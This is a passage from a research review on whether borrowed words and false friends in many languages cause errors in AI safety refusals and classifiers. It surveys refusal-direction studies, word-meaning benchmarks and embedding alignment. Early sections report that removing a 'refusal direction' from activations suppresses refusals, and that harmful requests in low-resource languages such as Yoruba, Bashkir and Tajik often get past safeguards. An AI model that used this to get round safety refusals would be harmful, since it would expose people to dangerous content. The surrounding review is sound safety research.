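Zhang and colleagues studied only the models' replies. Other researchers have looked for a shared refusal mechanism by measuring activations, the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a text. A layer's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends largely on one direction in this space. Researchers estimate it by subtraction:

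refusal direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues also showed that shifting activations along the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and that removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured the refusal direction in 14 languages. The directions were roughly parallel, and changing activations along the English direction also changed refusal rates in the other languages. This is good evidence that models refuse in much the same way in the languages where they refuse reliably.

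The models were still much less safe in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 (8B) complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. On a measure of this separation, where higher scores mean clearer separation, the model scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But the measure is an unreliable guide to safety. The model scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although it complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German.

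Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested one model, Qwen2.5 (14B):

| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
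| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly at right angles to it in the layer where Ivanova measured them, but were closer to it in other layers. Shifting activations along the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian, but only reduced it to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) likewise concludes that refusal is shared across languages in some model designs but not others.

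The smaller Qwen model tested by Wang and colleagues was as safe in Russian as in English. Bashkir has many Russian loanwords, but the shared vocabulary evidently did not make the model safe in Bashkir. However, Ivanova did not test the effect of loanwords. The requests were machine translations, and she was less confident in her checks of the Bashkir translations than of the others.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

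A refusal mechanism works only if a harmful request triggers it, whether or not languages share the mechanism. Researchers say a model "recognises" harm when its activations differ measurably between harmful and harmless requests. Recognition in this sense does not mean the model is aware of the harm or will refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different places in the input. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

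The researchers then asked models whether particular harmless requests could cause harm. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not, although it could make the model refuse the request itself. A model can therefore comply with a request it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages.

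Researchers disagree about whether models fail to recognize harmful requests in low-resource languages or recognize them but fail to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a harmfulness direction, measured in the models' internal activations for high-resource languages, also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages.

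The harmfulness scores were lower overall in low-resource languages, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the models refused. An operator who uses one threshold for every language faces the same problem. Aziz and colleagues adjusted for the shift using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 points to 54.5. They conclude that in many failures the models detected the harm but did not refuse.

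Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this test of recognition was too easy, because the harmless requests looked nothing like the harmful ones. They repeated it with harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, in the way that a programmer might ask how to kill a process. The AUC scores for one Qwen model were:

| Language | Obviously harmless requests | Harmless requests worded like harmful ones |
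|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the harder test, the score in Amharic was not far above guessing. A second model showed a similar pattern. Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the score fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese, although an automatic measure rated their translations about equally. But with only nine languages besides English, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of scarce training text from that of splitting words into many pieces. The paper also describes its test data inconsistently, at one point calling even the requests labelled harmful "safe requests", which is a reason to be cautious about the exact scores.

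The harder test is more relevant to borrowed words. A harmless German post about a *Shitstorm* poses the same sort of problem as the programmer's question, because both contain an alarming word that is harmless in context. A model might recognise an obvious request for a weapon in Swahili and still fail when the answer depends on which sense of a word is meant.

### What a misread word would do

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it recognises and none of the others. If it recognises 96% of harmful requests, it refuses about 91% of them. Now suppose a loanword has acquired a dangerous sense, but the model often reads it in its harmless English sense and recognises only 40% of the harmful requests that contain it. The model then refuses 38% of those requests, although its refusal mechanism has not changed. A refusal mechanism shared between languages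 therefore does not protect against misread words.

The mechanism would likewise make the model refuse a harmless request that it had misread as harmful. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) notes that models often give a shared word its meaning in the higher-resource language, such as reading German *Angel* ("fishing rod") as English "angel", so such misreadings are plausible.

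The evidence for shared refusal is therefore compatible with errors caused by borrowed words that have changed meaning. It suggests that these errors would arise mainly in the step before refusal, when the model judges whether a request is harmful.

### Could τ detect a changed meaning?

In principle, τ could capture a loanword's change of meaning. If a model missed the danger in a Japanese request because it read a loanword in its English sense, that request would have a positive τ in Japanese. The mistranslation of "drugs" shows that a difference in the meaning of one word can affect τ.

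Zhang and colleagues did not use τ for this purpose, and their data are poorly suited to it. The MultiJail requests are translations from English, and a competent translator avoids a loanword that would mislead the reader. The researchers did not label which requests contain loanwords or false friends. A high τ could also come from a mistranslation, a cultural difference or a judge's error. The judges disagreed more often about the requests with the most extreme τ values.

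Testers could instead apply the word swap described earlier to harmful requests, with the same control for loanwords that kept their English meaning. The loanword and native-word versions would correspond to the same English request, so they would share β and, for any one model, θ, δ and γ. If *a* is also the same, only τ can differ. In the example above, safe-reply rates of 0.33 with the loanword and 0.69 with the native word would mean the loanword added 1.5 to τ.

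## Whether models know which meaning a shared word has

Changed meanings can cause safety errors only if models sometimes take a word in the wrong sense, which the other three explanations do not require. Tests showing that models reliably pick the right sense would therefore be evidence against changed meanings as the cause. Tests of word meaning cannot confirm that cause, because a model that misreads a word may still make the right safety decision.

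Most of these tests use false friends, which native speakers can collect from existing reference works. Only a few include loanwords.

### StingrayBench

*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced StingrayBench, an early benchmark of this kind. Its 705 items, 446 false friends and 259 true cognates, cover four language pairs: English and German, Indonesian and Malay, Indonesian and Tagalog, and Chinese and Japanese. The name comes from *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog.

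To make an item for *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog, an Indonesian speaker wrote a sentence meaning "This morning, I feel so happy." A Tagalog speaker translated it using *umaga*, the Tagalog word for "morning", and then replaced *umaga* with *pagi*, which made the sentence absurd. Most false friends also have an item made in the opposite direction, in which the Tagalog sentence makes sense and the Indonesian one does not.

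The researchers used the sentences in two tasks. In one, the model received both sentences and had to decide whether only the first, only the second or both were appropriate, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the other, the model received a single sentence and had to decide whether a particular word was used correctly, so guessing would be right half the time. This yes-or-no task should be easier, because the question draws attention to the word.

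The models tested were from 2024 and included GPT-4o mini and open models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Several averaged 90% or more on true cognates, but most scored close to chance on false friends. They generally did best on English-German false friends. Larger models tended to do better, except on Indonesian and Malay, where size made no clear difference.

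Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect that Malay is the exception because it is so similar to Indonesian that models have trouble keeping the two apart. A shortage of Malay text does not explain the result, since the models did better on both Indonesian and Tagalog, and common training collections contain less Tagalog than Malay.

The researchers combined a model's accuracy in the two languages of a pair, *a₁* and *a₂*, into a comprehension score:

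comprehension = √((a₁² + a₂²) ÷ 2)

This formula gives higher scores to uneven results. A model with 60% accuracy in both languages scores 0.60, while one with 100% in one language and 0% in the other scores 0.71. The researchers therefore also calculated a bias score, which is zero when a model does equally well in both languages and increases with the gap between the two results.

The bias scores matter here because the explanation based on changed meanings requires models to favour one language's sense, usually the English one, and not just confuse the two. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* reports that StingrayBench showed a preference for the language with more training data, but every model had a low bias score on false friends. The clear preferences appeared on true cognates, where some models favoured the larger language and others the smaller one. StingrayBench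 is therefore good evidence that the models of 2024 confused false friends, but weak evidence that they systematically chose the larger language's sense.

### Two loanwords that look alike

Cahyawijaya and colleagues discuss false friends such as *polisi*, which means "police" in Indonesian and "policy" in Malay. Indonesian borrowed the word from Dutch *politie* ("police"), and Malay from English *policy*.

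The two words come from different donor words that ended up with the same spelling, and neither changed its meaning. A model that takes Malay *polisi* to mean "police" is therefore applying a neighbouring language's sense, when the donor's sense would have been correct. This could still cause a safety error if, for instance, a classifier took a harmless Malay post about fighting a government *polisi* for a threat against the police. A tester who found such an error and knew only that *polisi* was a loanword might wrongly blame a change of meaning.

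### Newer models on Arabic and Hebrew

*When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,858 pairs of similar Arabic and Hebrew words. The benchmark, SemCog Bench, contains 858 pairs of true cognates, 364 of false friends and 636 of loanwords. One pair of false friends is Arabic *lahm* ("meat") and Hebrew *lehem* ("bread"), which come from the same ancient root.

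As in StingrayBench, the models had to decide whether an Arabic sentence, a Hebrew sentence or both made sense. A model from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the original sentences, and an annotator checked them. For the false friends, the annotator then translated each sentence into the other language and put in the wrong word. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | True cognates | False friends | Loanwords |
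|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 35.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 57.7% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.5% | 50.8% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 90.7% | 58.0% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 80.1% | 8.1% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.0% | 50.1% | 19.3% |
| *Always answering "both"* | *100%* | *0%* | *100%* |

The high scores on true cognates and loanwords may overstate how well the models understand these words, because "both" is the right answer to every question in those two groups. A model that always answered "both" would get them all right without understanding any of the words, and Llama 3.3 came close to doing this. The strong results on true cognates in StingrayBench have the same weakness.

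DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, seldom answered "both". It scored 50.1% on false friends, about what a model would get by never choosing "both" and picking one of the two sentences at random.

GPT-5.4's results reflect some real ability. It failed to accept both sentences for only 11.3% of the true cognates, but it correctly rejected the absurd sentence for 57.7% of the false-friend items, a difference of 46.4 points. The difference for GPT-4o was 30.2 points, so GPT-5.4 is better at telling the two kinds of item apart, not just more likely to reject sentences.

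Even so, GPT-5.4's score of 57.7% does not mean that it misreads more than 40% of false friends in ordinary text. To answer correctly, it had to notice that one of the sentences was absurd. People mostly write sentences that make sense, and a model might understand a word in such a sentence but overlook its misuse elsewhere. The researchers also limited answers to 20 tokens where a model's interface allowed it, which left little room for reasoning. Some of the labels are debatable too. A second annotator who checked a sample of the cognates and false friends disagreed with the first on 15% of the pairs.

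In a separate task, models classified each pair as true cognates, false friends or loanwords. Given only the two words, GPT-5.4 classified 81.9% of all pairs correctly but only 47.0% of the false friends. Adding a sentence for each word raised its overall accuracy to 92.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.9% to 89.0%. These gains support the objection that modern models can use context to work out a word's sense, although the researchers had asked for sentences that made the meanings clear. However, adding the sentences lowered the accuracy of Aya-23 (8B), a small multilingual model, by 13.1 points.

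Changing the script had a much larger effect on the task of choosing between sentences, where automatic romanization reduced GPT-5.4's overall accuracy from 79.0% to 24.3%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Unfamiliar spelling might therefore cause some errors by making a model misread a word. If so, the explanations based on spelling and on meaning would both be partly right.

But the drop is hard to interpret. Adding the short vowels that Arabic and Hebrew writers normally leave out lowered GPT-5.4's score almost as much, by 45.9 points. An automatic tool added those vowels, and any mistakes it made could have led the model to reject a sensible sentence. Gemma 4's score fell about as much as GPT-5.4's, and its answers changed in a way that fits this explanation. On true cognates and loanwords, it often stopped answering "both" and chose only the Hebrew sentence when the text had vowel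 marks and only the Arabic one when it was romanized.

### Why the loanword score is not evidence about changed meanings

GPT-5.4 scored 90.2% on loanwords, but this score doesn't show how well newer models handle borrowed words whose meanings differ between languages. Liang and colleagues kept a pair of loanwords only if Arabic and Hebrew had borrowed the word from the same outside language and used it in the same sense, as they do with "sushi". They instructed annotators to reject loanwords whose meanings were completely different in the two languages.

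Such words could not easily enter the benchmark as false friends either, because annotators had to reject borrowings from English in that group. An English word that had changed its meaning in Hebrew but not in Arabic therefore belonged in neither group. The annotators dropped 88 of the 724 candidate loanword pairs, for reasons that also included rare words and proper names. Any pairs with different meanings would have been among those 88, and a test of changed meanings would need those pairs.

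The annotators also excluded words found only in Arabic dialects, which leaves out much of everyday speech. They compared the Arabic meaning with the Hebrew one, not with the meaning in the donor language, so a word that had changed in the same way in both languages could have stayed in the benchmark without being marked as changed.

### Close languages and easy languages

In *False Friends or Cognates?*, Vázquez Abuín, Camacho-Collados and Garcia (2026) tested models on words shared by Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. They also found clear progress in recent years, especially among larger models, while smaller ones struggled. Models tended to do worse when the languages were more closely related, as with Indonesian and Malay.

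The weakness of small models matters for safety classifiers because a service that checks every message has a reason to use a small, cheap model. Its filter may therefore confuse words that the chatbot interprets correctly.

In *Doppelganger-JC* (2025), Kitamura, Huang and Aizawa tested models on words that are written the same way in Japanese and Chinese but have entirely different meanings. The tasks covered translation and word meaning, both with and without context. Models did much worse than people. They tended to interpret a word in whichever language they understood more easily, which the researchers call the "homograph shortcut". Mistakes were more likely when the word was the same part of speech in both languages, presumably because the wrong meaning still fit the grammar of the sentence.

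This benchmark comes closer than the others to testing loanwords whose meanings have changed. In a Japanese version of the paper, Kitamura and colleagues explain that Japanese and Chinese have influenced each other throughout their history, and that some shared words came to mean completely different things in the two languages. But the researchers chose words for their present-day meanings and did not set out to compare borrowed words with others.

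A model that relies on the homograph shortcut would behave roughly as the explanation based on changed meanings predicts, except that it would apply the sense from the language it handles best, whether or not that language was the donor. That language is usually the donor when German or Japanese borrows an English word, but not when English is the borrower. English *thug*, for example, comes from Hindi *thag*, a swindler. A model using the shortcut might read a romanized Hindi complaint about a swindler as a complaint about a violent criminal, even though the Hindi word never changed its meaning.

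### English senses in other languages

*Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (January 2026) measured how much models carry English meanings into other languages. The researchers took 100 English words with many meanings and had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages. "Tie", for instance, became the French *cravate* (necktie). They then asked 16 models for five different meanings of each translated word, with examples. One model gave *cravate* another sense of the English "tie" and produced a French sentence about trees tied together with neckties.

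A judge model compared each meaning with dictionary entries in the target language. The average share it rejected ranged from 20% for Apertus-70B to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers checked the Llama models' rejected meanings against an English dictionary, about 70% matched English senses. This suggests that most of the mistakes came from English rather than random invention.

The instruction to give exactly five meanings raises these percentages because it forces models to make mistakes whenever a word has fewer. If a dictionary lists four senses, even a perfect model has to give one invalid answer, for an error rate of 20%. The researchers therefore use the rates to rank models, not to estimate how often they misread words in ordinary use.

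The judge is another source of doubt, since it agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time. The dictionaries may also have differed in quality. Claude Sonnet 4 had 44.0% of its meanings rejected in Spanish but only 14.6% in Italian, and GPT-4.1 showed almost the same gap. Both models are unlikely to be so much worse at Spanish than Italian, and the researchers mention thin dictionary coverage as a possible cause.

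The 70% figure also needs a comparison, but the researchers do not report how many unrelated meanings would have matched by chance. They chose English words with as many senses as possible, so an English dictionary would accept a wide range of meanings for them. The study also gave the models each word by itself, so it does not test whether they would choose the English sense in a sentence that clearly called for another.

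The study contains little evidence about loanwords because the researchers deliberately avoided many of them. They told GPT-4o not to use katakana, the script normally used for foreign words in Japanese, because they considered such words intentional borrowings that would confuse the results. This makes sense for their purpose, since a word borrowed from English may correctly keep its English meaning, but it also excludes words such as *kanningu* ("cheating"), whose meaning has changed. The instruction applied only to Japanese, so the lists for the other eight languages may include some loanwords, but the study doesn't report separate results for them.

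### English loanwords in Croatian

In a smaller study, *Educational Implications of Lexicographic Misalignment*, Proroković (2025) gave GPT-5 about 80 English words used in Croatian texts and asked, in Croatian, what meanings, if any, each word has in Croatian. He had earlier worked on a similar study of GPT-4o with the same words.

GPT-5 often added English senses that Proroković could not find in Croatian use. It gave *round* as young Croatians' word for a round of drinks, and it produced a verb, *touchati*, from "touch". When he asked about *slow*, it first explained how to translate the English word. After he clarified the question, it gave some real Croatian uses, such as *slow food*, and some doubtful ones, such as *Živim slow* ("I live slow").

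Some of these replies were better than they might appear. GPT-5 listed "angry" as a meaning of *cross* and gave the example *Nemoj biti cross* ("Don't be cross"), which Proroković treats as a probable carry-over from English. But GPT-5 also explained that this sense has entered Croatian only in jokes, and it gave the established sporting sense, a cross-country race. Adding other meanings to the local one is a less serious fault than replacing it with the English one. GPT-5 might have had no difficulty with a Croatian sentence about running a *cross*.

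Proroković found that GPT-5 gave more meanings for the rarer loanwords, and suggests that it relied on English where its training data included little Croatian. If so, rare and recent loanwords would be the most likely to mislead a safety system. But his figures support this explanation only weakly. The number of meanings differed significantly among three groups of words divided by frequency, but the correlation between a word's frequency and its number of meanings was only −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The rarer words also received more meanings when he asked about their use in English, so they may simply have many English senses.

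The study gives examples of errors and counts of meanings, but no overall error rate. Proroković checked doubtful uses through web and corpus searches, which can easily miss slang. He reports a modest improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

### Spotting a loanword and knowing what it means

A model that could recognise borrowed words might handle them better, for instance by checking their meaning more carefully. Sousa Silva and Ahmadi tested whether models can find the loanwords in a sentence, using ConLoan, a ten-language dataset that Ahmadi and other colleagues had published earlier in 2025. Its annotators marked the loanwords in each sentence and wrote a second version with native words in their place. In a Portuguese sentence about selling a franchise, for example, they replaced *franchise* with *franquia*.

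The researchers measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of the marked words that really are loanwords) with recall (the share of the loanwords that the model marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest average F1 score of the three chatbots in the study, at 0.466. GPT-4.1 scored 0.410 and Llama 3 (8B) scored 0.231. German was the hardest language for all three. For comparison, a model that marks twelve words as loanwords in a text containing ten, and is right about five of them, has a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.45.

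Further training helped a lot. XLM-R, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.851 when the researchers trained it on four fifths of ConLoan and tested it on the rest. In German it scored 0.881, compared with 0.168 for Gemini. Part of this gain probably came from learning how ConLoan's annotators distinguished loanwords from other words.

That line is disputed, so ignorance does not fully explain the low scores. The chatbots sometimes marked Portuguese *filosofia* ("philosophy") as a loanword, which the study counts as a mistake because the word is now fully integrated into Portuguese. Under Haspelmath's purely historical definition, the chatbots were arguably right. Other errors were clearer, such as marking "NASA" as a loanword. On average, the chatbots did best when they were not given a definition.

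Finding a loanword and understanding it are different skills. A model could mark *Shitstorm* as an English loan in a German sentence and still treat it as being as strong as it is in English. Another could correctly translate *kanningu* as "cheating" without any information about its origin.

The labels in such datasets often don't indicate what a word means. Under the guidelines for *Detecting Unassimilated Borrowings in Spanish* (2022), annotators mark pseudo-anglicisms as English borrowings, including Spanish *footing*, which means jogging. A model that labels *footing* as English is scored as correct even if it interprets the word as "foothold". *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) found a similar gap in tests of words that English shares with Spanish, French or German. How well models identified false friends in isolation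 did not correlate with how well they understood word meanings.

The earlier work on ConLoan also found that language models gave a higher probability to the original sentences with loanwords than to the versions with native words. Translation systems also did worse on the native versions. Loanwords, then, are not especially unfamiliar to models. But the native versions may sound unnatural for other reasons. In the Portuguese example, the annotators left the masculine article *um* in front of the feminine noun *franquia*, a mistake that should lower the sentence's probability however well the model handles loanwords.

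### Meanings that change only a little

StingrayBench and SemCog Bench mostly contrast words whose meanings are completely different, such as "morning" and "stingray". Borrowed words often change less than that. German *Shitstorm* has a narrower meaning than its English source but still means an uproar. SemCog Bench does not count two words as false friends if they share even one meaning, so a pair like this would not qualify.

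StingrayBench includes some words whose meanings only partly overlap, such as *pelatih*, which means "trainer" in both Indonesian and Malay but can also mean "trainee" in Malay. Small differences like these may be harder to notice, since a sentence often still makes sense with the wrong meaning.

The tests also don't measure how offensive a word is. A model might define *Shitstorm* correctly and still flag a harmless post for obscenity, so good results on false friends don't show that a model can handle changes in offensiveness.

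Researchers already have material for a better test. In *Friend or Foe?*, Uban and colleagues (2025) published lists of borrowings in five Romance languages, separating those that kept a shared meaning from "deceptive" ones that did not. They made the lists automatically, so native speakers would need to check them. ConLoan supplies the native alternatives for loanwords that the word swap described earlier requires, but it does not mark which loanwords changed meaning. None of the studies described here measured a safety decision.

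### Asking about the meaning and the risk

To connect the two, a tester could put the same sentence to a model twice in separate sessions, once to ask what the loanword means there and once to ask whether the text is safe. Suppose the test has 200 harmless sentences, each containing a loanword that became milder when speakers borrowed it, and the model gives the right meaning for 160 of them. These are some of the possible results, with invented numbers:

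| Flagged when the meaning was right | Flagged when the meaning was wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 160 (5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | Misread words cause many of the false alarms |
| 8 of 160 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | Misreading makes no difference |
| 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | The model flags the words even when it understands them |

Sentences that a model misreads might also be harder in other ways, so the tester should apply the word swap to them too.

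This method would work for chatbots, but many safety classifiers return only a label, so a tester cannot ask them what a word means. The tester would have to examine such a classifier's embeddings to find out which sense it has assigned to the word.

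## Whether embeddings keep the meanings of a shared word apart

A tester could find out which sense a classifier has assigned to German *Shitstorm* by measuring the distance between the word's embedding and that of the English word. Researchers have measured such distances for many shared words, but usually to study translation, reading or language learning rather than safety.

### One stored embedding, two senses

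A language model stores one embedding for each piece in its vocabulary and starts from it in every language, before adjusting it to the surrounding text. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

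Dutch *brand*, for example, means "fire". Suppose a toy model has embeddings with only two coordinates, (1, 0) for "fire" and (0, 1) for "company". If it stores a single embedding for *brand* and learns equally from Dutch and English, that embedding might end up at (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of 0.71 to both "fire" and "company". At this stage the Dutch word and the English word are identical. The surrounding text can then move them apart:

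| Surrounding text | Dutch *brand* | English *brand* | Similarity of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Vague | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.92 |
| Clear | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.22 |

The balance of languages in the training text also matters. If three quarters of the uses of *brand* are English, the stored embedding might be (0.25, 0.75), with a similarity of 0.95 to "company" and only 0.32 to "fire". The embedding is then closer to the English sense even when the word appears in a Dutch sentence, and a short post may not contain enough information to correct this. A shared vocabulary entry could therefore lead a model to give the Dutch word its English meaning.

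### How languages come to share a space

Embeddings from two languages are aligned if words and sentences with the same meaning lie close together. Shared word pieces are one likely cause of this alignment. Names, numbers and loanwords occur in both languages, and training a single embedding on text from both can bring the embeddings of the surrounding words closer together.

Embeddings from different languages can also line up because words appear in similar contexts. People mention dogs near barking and leads in any language, so the relations between words are much the same. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with models that had each learned only one language and shared no vocabulary. On a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, translated sentences averaged 0.78 across 36 language pairs, compared with 0.17 when the researchers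 shuffled the sentences to break the matches. Rotating one model's embeddings was enough to line them up with another's. When the researchers inserted a rotated English embedding into a German model that was completing a sentence about a capital city, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer.

Many developers also add translated sentence pairs to the training text. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models on English and Finnish, with translated pairs making up between 0% and 5% of the text. The representations of the two languages ended up about equally well aligned in all four models. The translations may have sped up alignment early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of neurons that responded to only one language.

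Leino and Tiedemann's results also show why a raw cosine similarity can mislead. In the middle layers, translations scored high, but so did random pairs of English and Finnish sentences, because the models' embeddings all lay in a narrow region. A similarity of 0.8 therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the score for unrelated text.

### Measuring how far a meaning has moved

Once the embeddings of two languages share a space, researchers can measure how far the meanings of related words have diverged. *A Computational Approach to Measuring the Semantic Divergence of Cognates* (Uban, Ciobanu and Dinu, 2020) compared 3,218 sets of words that five Romance languages had inherited from Latin. It used embeddings trained on Wikipedia, with one for each word in each language, and rotated them into a common space. The average similarity was 0.70 between Spanish and Portuguese,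 but 0.56 to 0.58 between Romanian and the other four languages.

They treated a pair as false friends if some other word in the second language was closer to the first word than its cognate was. The size of the mismatch was:

falseness = similarity to the closest word − similarity to the cognate

In the embeddings, French *prix* ("price" or "prize") is closer to Spanish *premio* ("prize") than to its cognate *prez*, an old word for honour, and *prix* and *prez* have a falseness score of 0.67. The method correctly classified 81% of 710 Spanish and Portuguese word pairs and found about three quarters of the false friends among them.

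Uban and colleagues also describe "soft" false friends, which differ mainly in nuance. Romanian *amic* and Italian *amico* both mean "friend", but the Romanian word suggests a more distant friend. *Shitstorm* is a similar case.

The results for English are more relevant to borrowing. In a smaller set of 305 word groups, the similarities between English and Romance words formed two clusters. Uban and colleagues suggest that one cluster may contain words that English borrowed directly, which kept more of their meaning, and the other may contain words with more complicated histories. They did not check this. If they are right, most direct loans would cause few problems for a safety system.

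Takamura and colleagues mapped Japanese embeddings into an English space and compared 1,347 loanwords with their English sources. Words for musical instruments and technical terms had changed least in meaning, with "piano" having a similarity score of 0.89. *Kanningu*, from "cunning", was closer to "cheating" than "cunning" was, by 0.27, and *penshon*, from "pension", was closer to "hotel" than "pension" was, by 0.45.

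The researchers then examined the 100 words with the lowest similarities by hand. Of these, 57 did have different meanings in English and Japanese. Another 21 scored low because Japanese merges some English sounds, so that "lighter" and "writer" become the same word, and 19 scored low because the loanword often appears in names. The remaining three probably had inaccurate embeddings. A safety team could use such a ranking to find words that may have changed meaning, but would need native speakers to check them.

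A low similarity can also mean that the two languages' embedding spaces are poorly aligned for that kind of word. In *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, Peng and Søgaard (2024) aligned each language with English, using 4,397 concepts with names in seven languages, and checked how often the nearest English word was the right one. It was right more often for abstract concepts, such as happiness, than for physical ones, such as vehicles, in all 24 comparisons they report for their main models. With Llama 2 (13B), for example, the match from French was right for 63% of abstract concepts and 50% of physical ones.

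The abstract words had more dictionary senses on average (2.94, against 1.96), so ambiguity does not explain the difference. Peng and Søgaard attribute it to frequency, because the typical abstract word appeared more than twice as often in English Wikipedia. They did not repeat the test with words of equal frequency. If frequency is the cause, rare slang should be among the worst-aligned words, borrowed or not.

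Uban et al. and Takamura et al. both started with separate embeddings for each language. Their results show that the contexts in which people use a word are often enough to reveal a changed meaning. They do not show that a multilingual model uses this information, because such a model may have only one entry for both words. Whether the words share an entry depends partly on script. Japanese writers normally spell *kanningu* in katakana, so it shares no entry with "cunning", whereas *Shitstorm* is likely to share its pieces with the English word.

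### When Dutch and English share an entry

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, tested what sharing an entry does. They listed 2,806 words that have the same spelling and meaning in Dutch and English, including cognates and loanwords. They also listed 511 false friends, such as *brand*, which share only their spelling. They then trained four small models on text that was three quarters Dutch. The two languages shared entries for all these words in the first model, only for the words with the same meaning in the second, only for the false friends in the third, and for none of them in the fourth.

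The researchers averaged each word's embeddings over up to 500 Dutch sentences and, separately, up to 500 English ones. A shared entry made the two averages similar whether or not the meanings matched. Separate entries kept the averages apart, even for words such as *winter* that mean the same in both languages. The effect was still present in the last of the 12 layers, after the models had processed the surrounding words, and layer 5 gave very similar results.

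The researchers also measured surprisal, which is high when a model finds a word hard to predict:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the text before it)

Surprisal is higher for less probable words. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. In sentences from earlier reading experiments, words with shared entries, even false friends, had lower surprisal than comparison words that exist in only one language. Bilingual people usually read words with a shared meaning faster than other words, but they read false friends at the same speed or more slowly. The only model that showed this human pattern was the one that limited shared entries to words with the same meaning.

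Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a model, so the advantage for false friends does not show that sharing an entry helped the models understand them. For example, one test sentence began with the Dutch for "The images of the", and a model can expect *brand* next without representing it as meaning "fire". The advantage came largely from extra training, because a shared entry is trained on both languages. When the researchers accounted for how often each word occurred in Dutch and in English, the difference between false friends and comparison words was no longer statistically significant.

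The study did not separate loanwords from cognates, so it cannot show whether borrowing makes a difference. The researchers also left out words that are partly false friends, such as *monster*, which in Dutch can mean "monster" or "sample". Many borrowed words probably belong to this group, having kept one sense and gained another.

### Does shared vocabulary help or harm?

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, asked whether shared entries help a model apply what it learns in one language to another. They trained 24 models, four for each of six language pairs, and varied which word pieces the two languages shared. They then trained the models on an English task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested them in the other language. Guessing would give about 33%:

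| Second language | All shared pieces | Only similar meanings | Only dissimilar meanings | No shared pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
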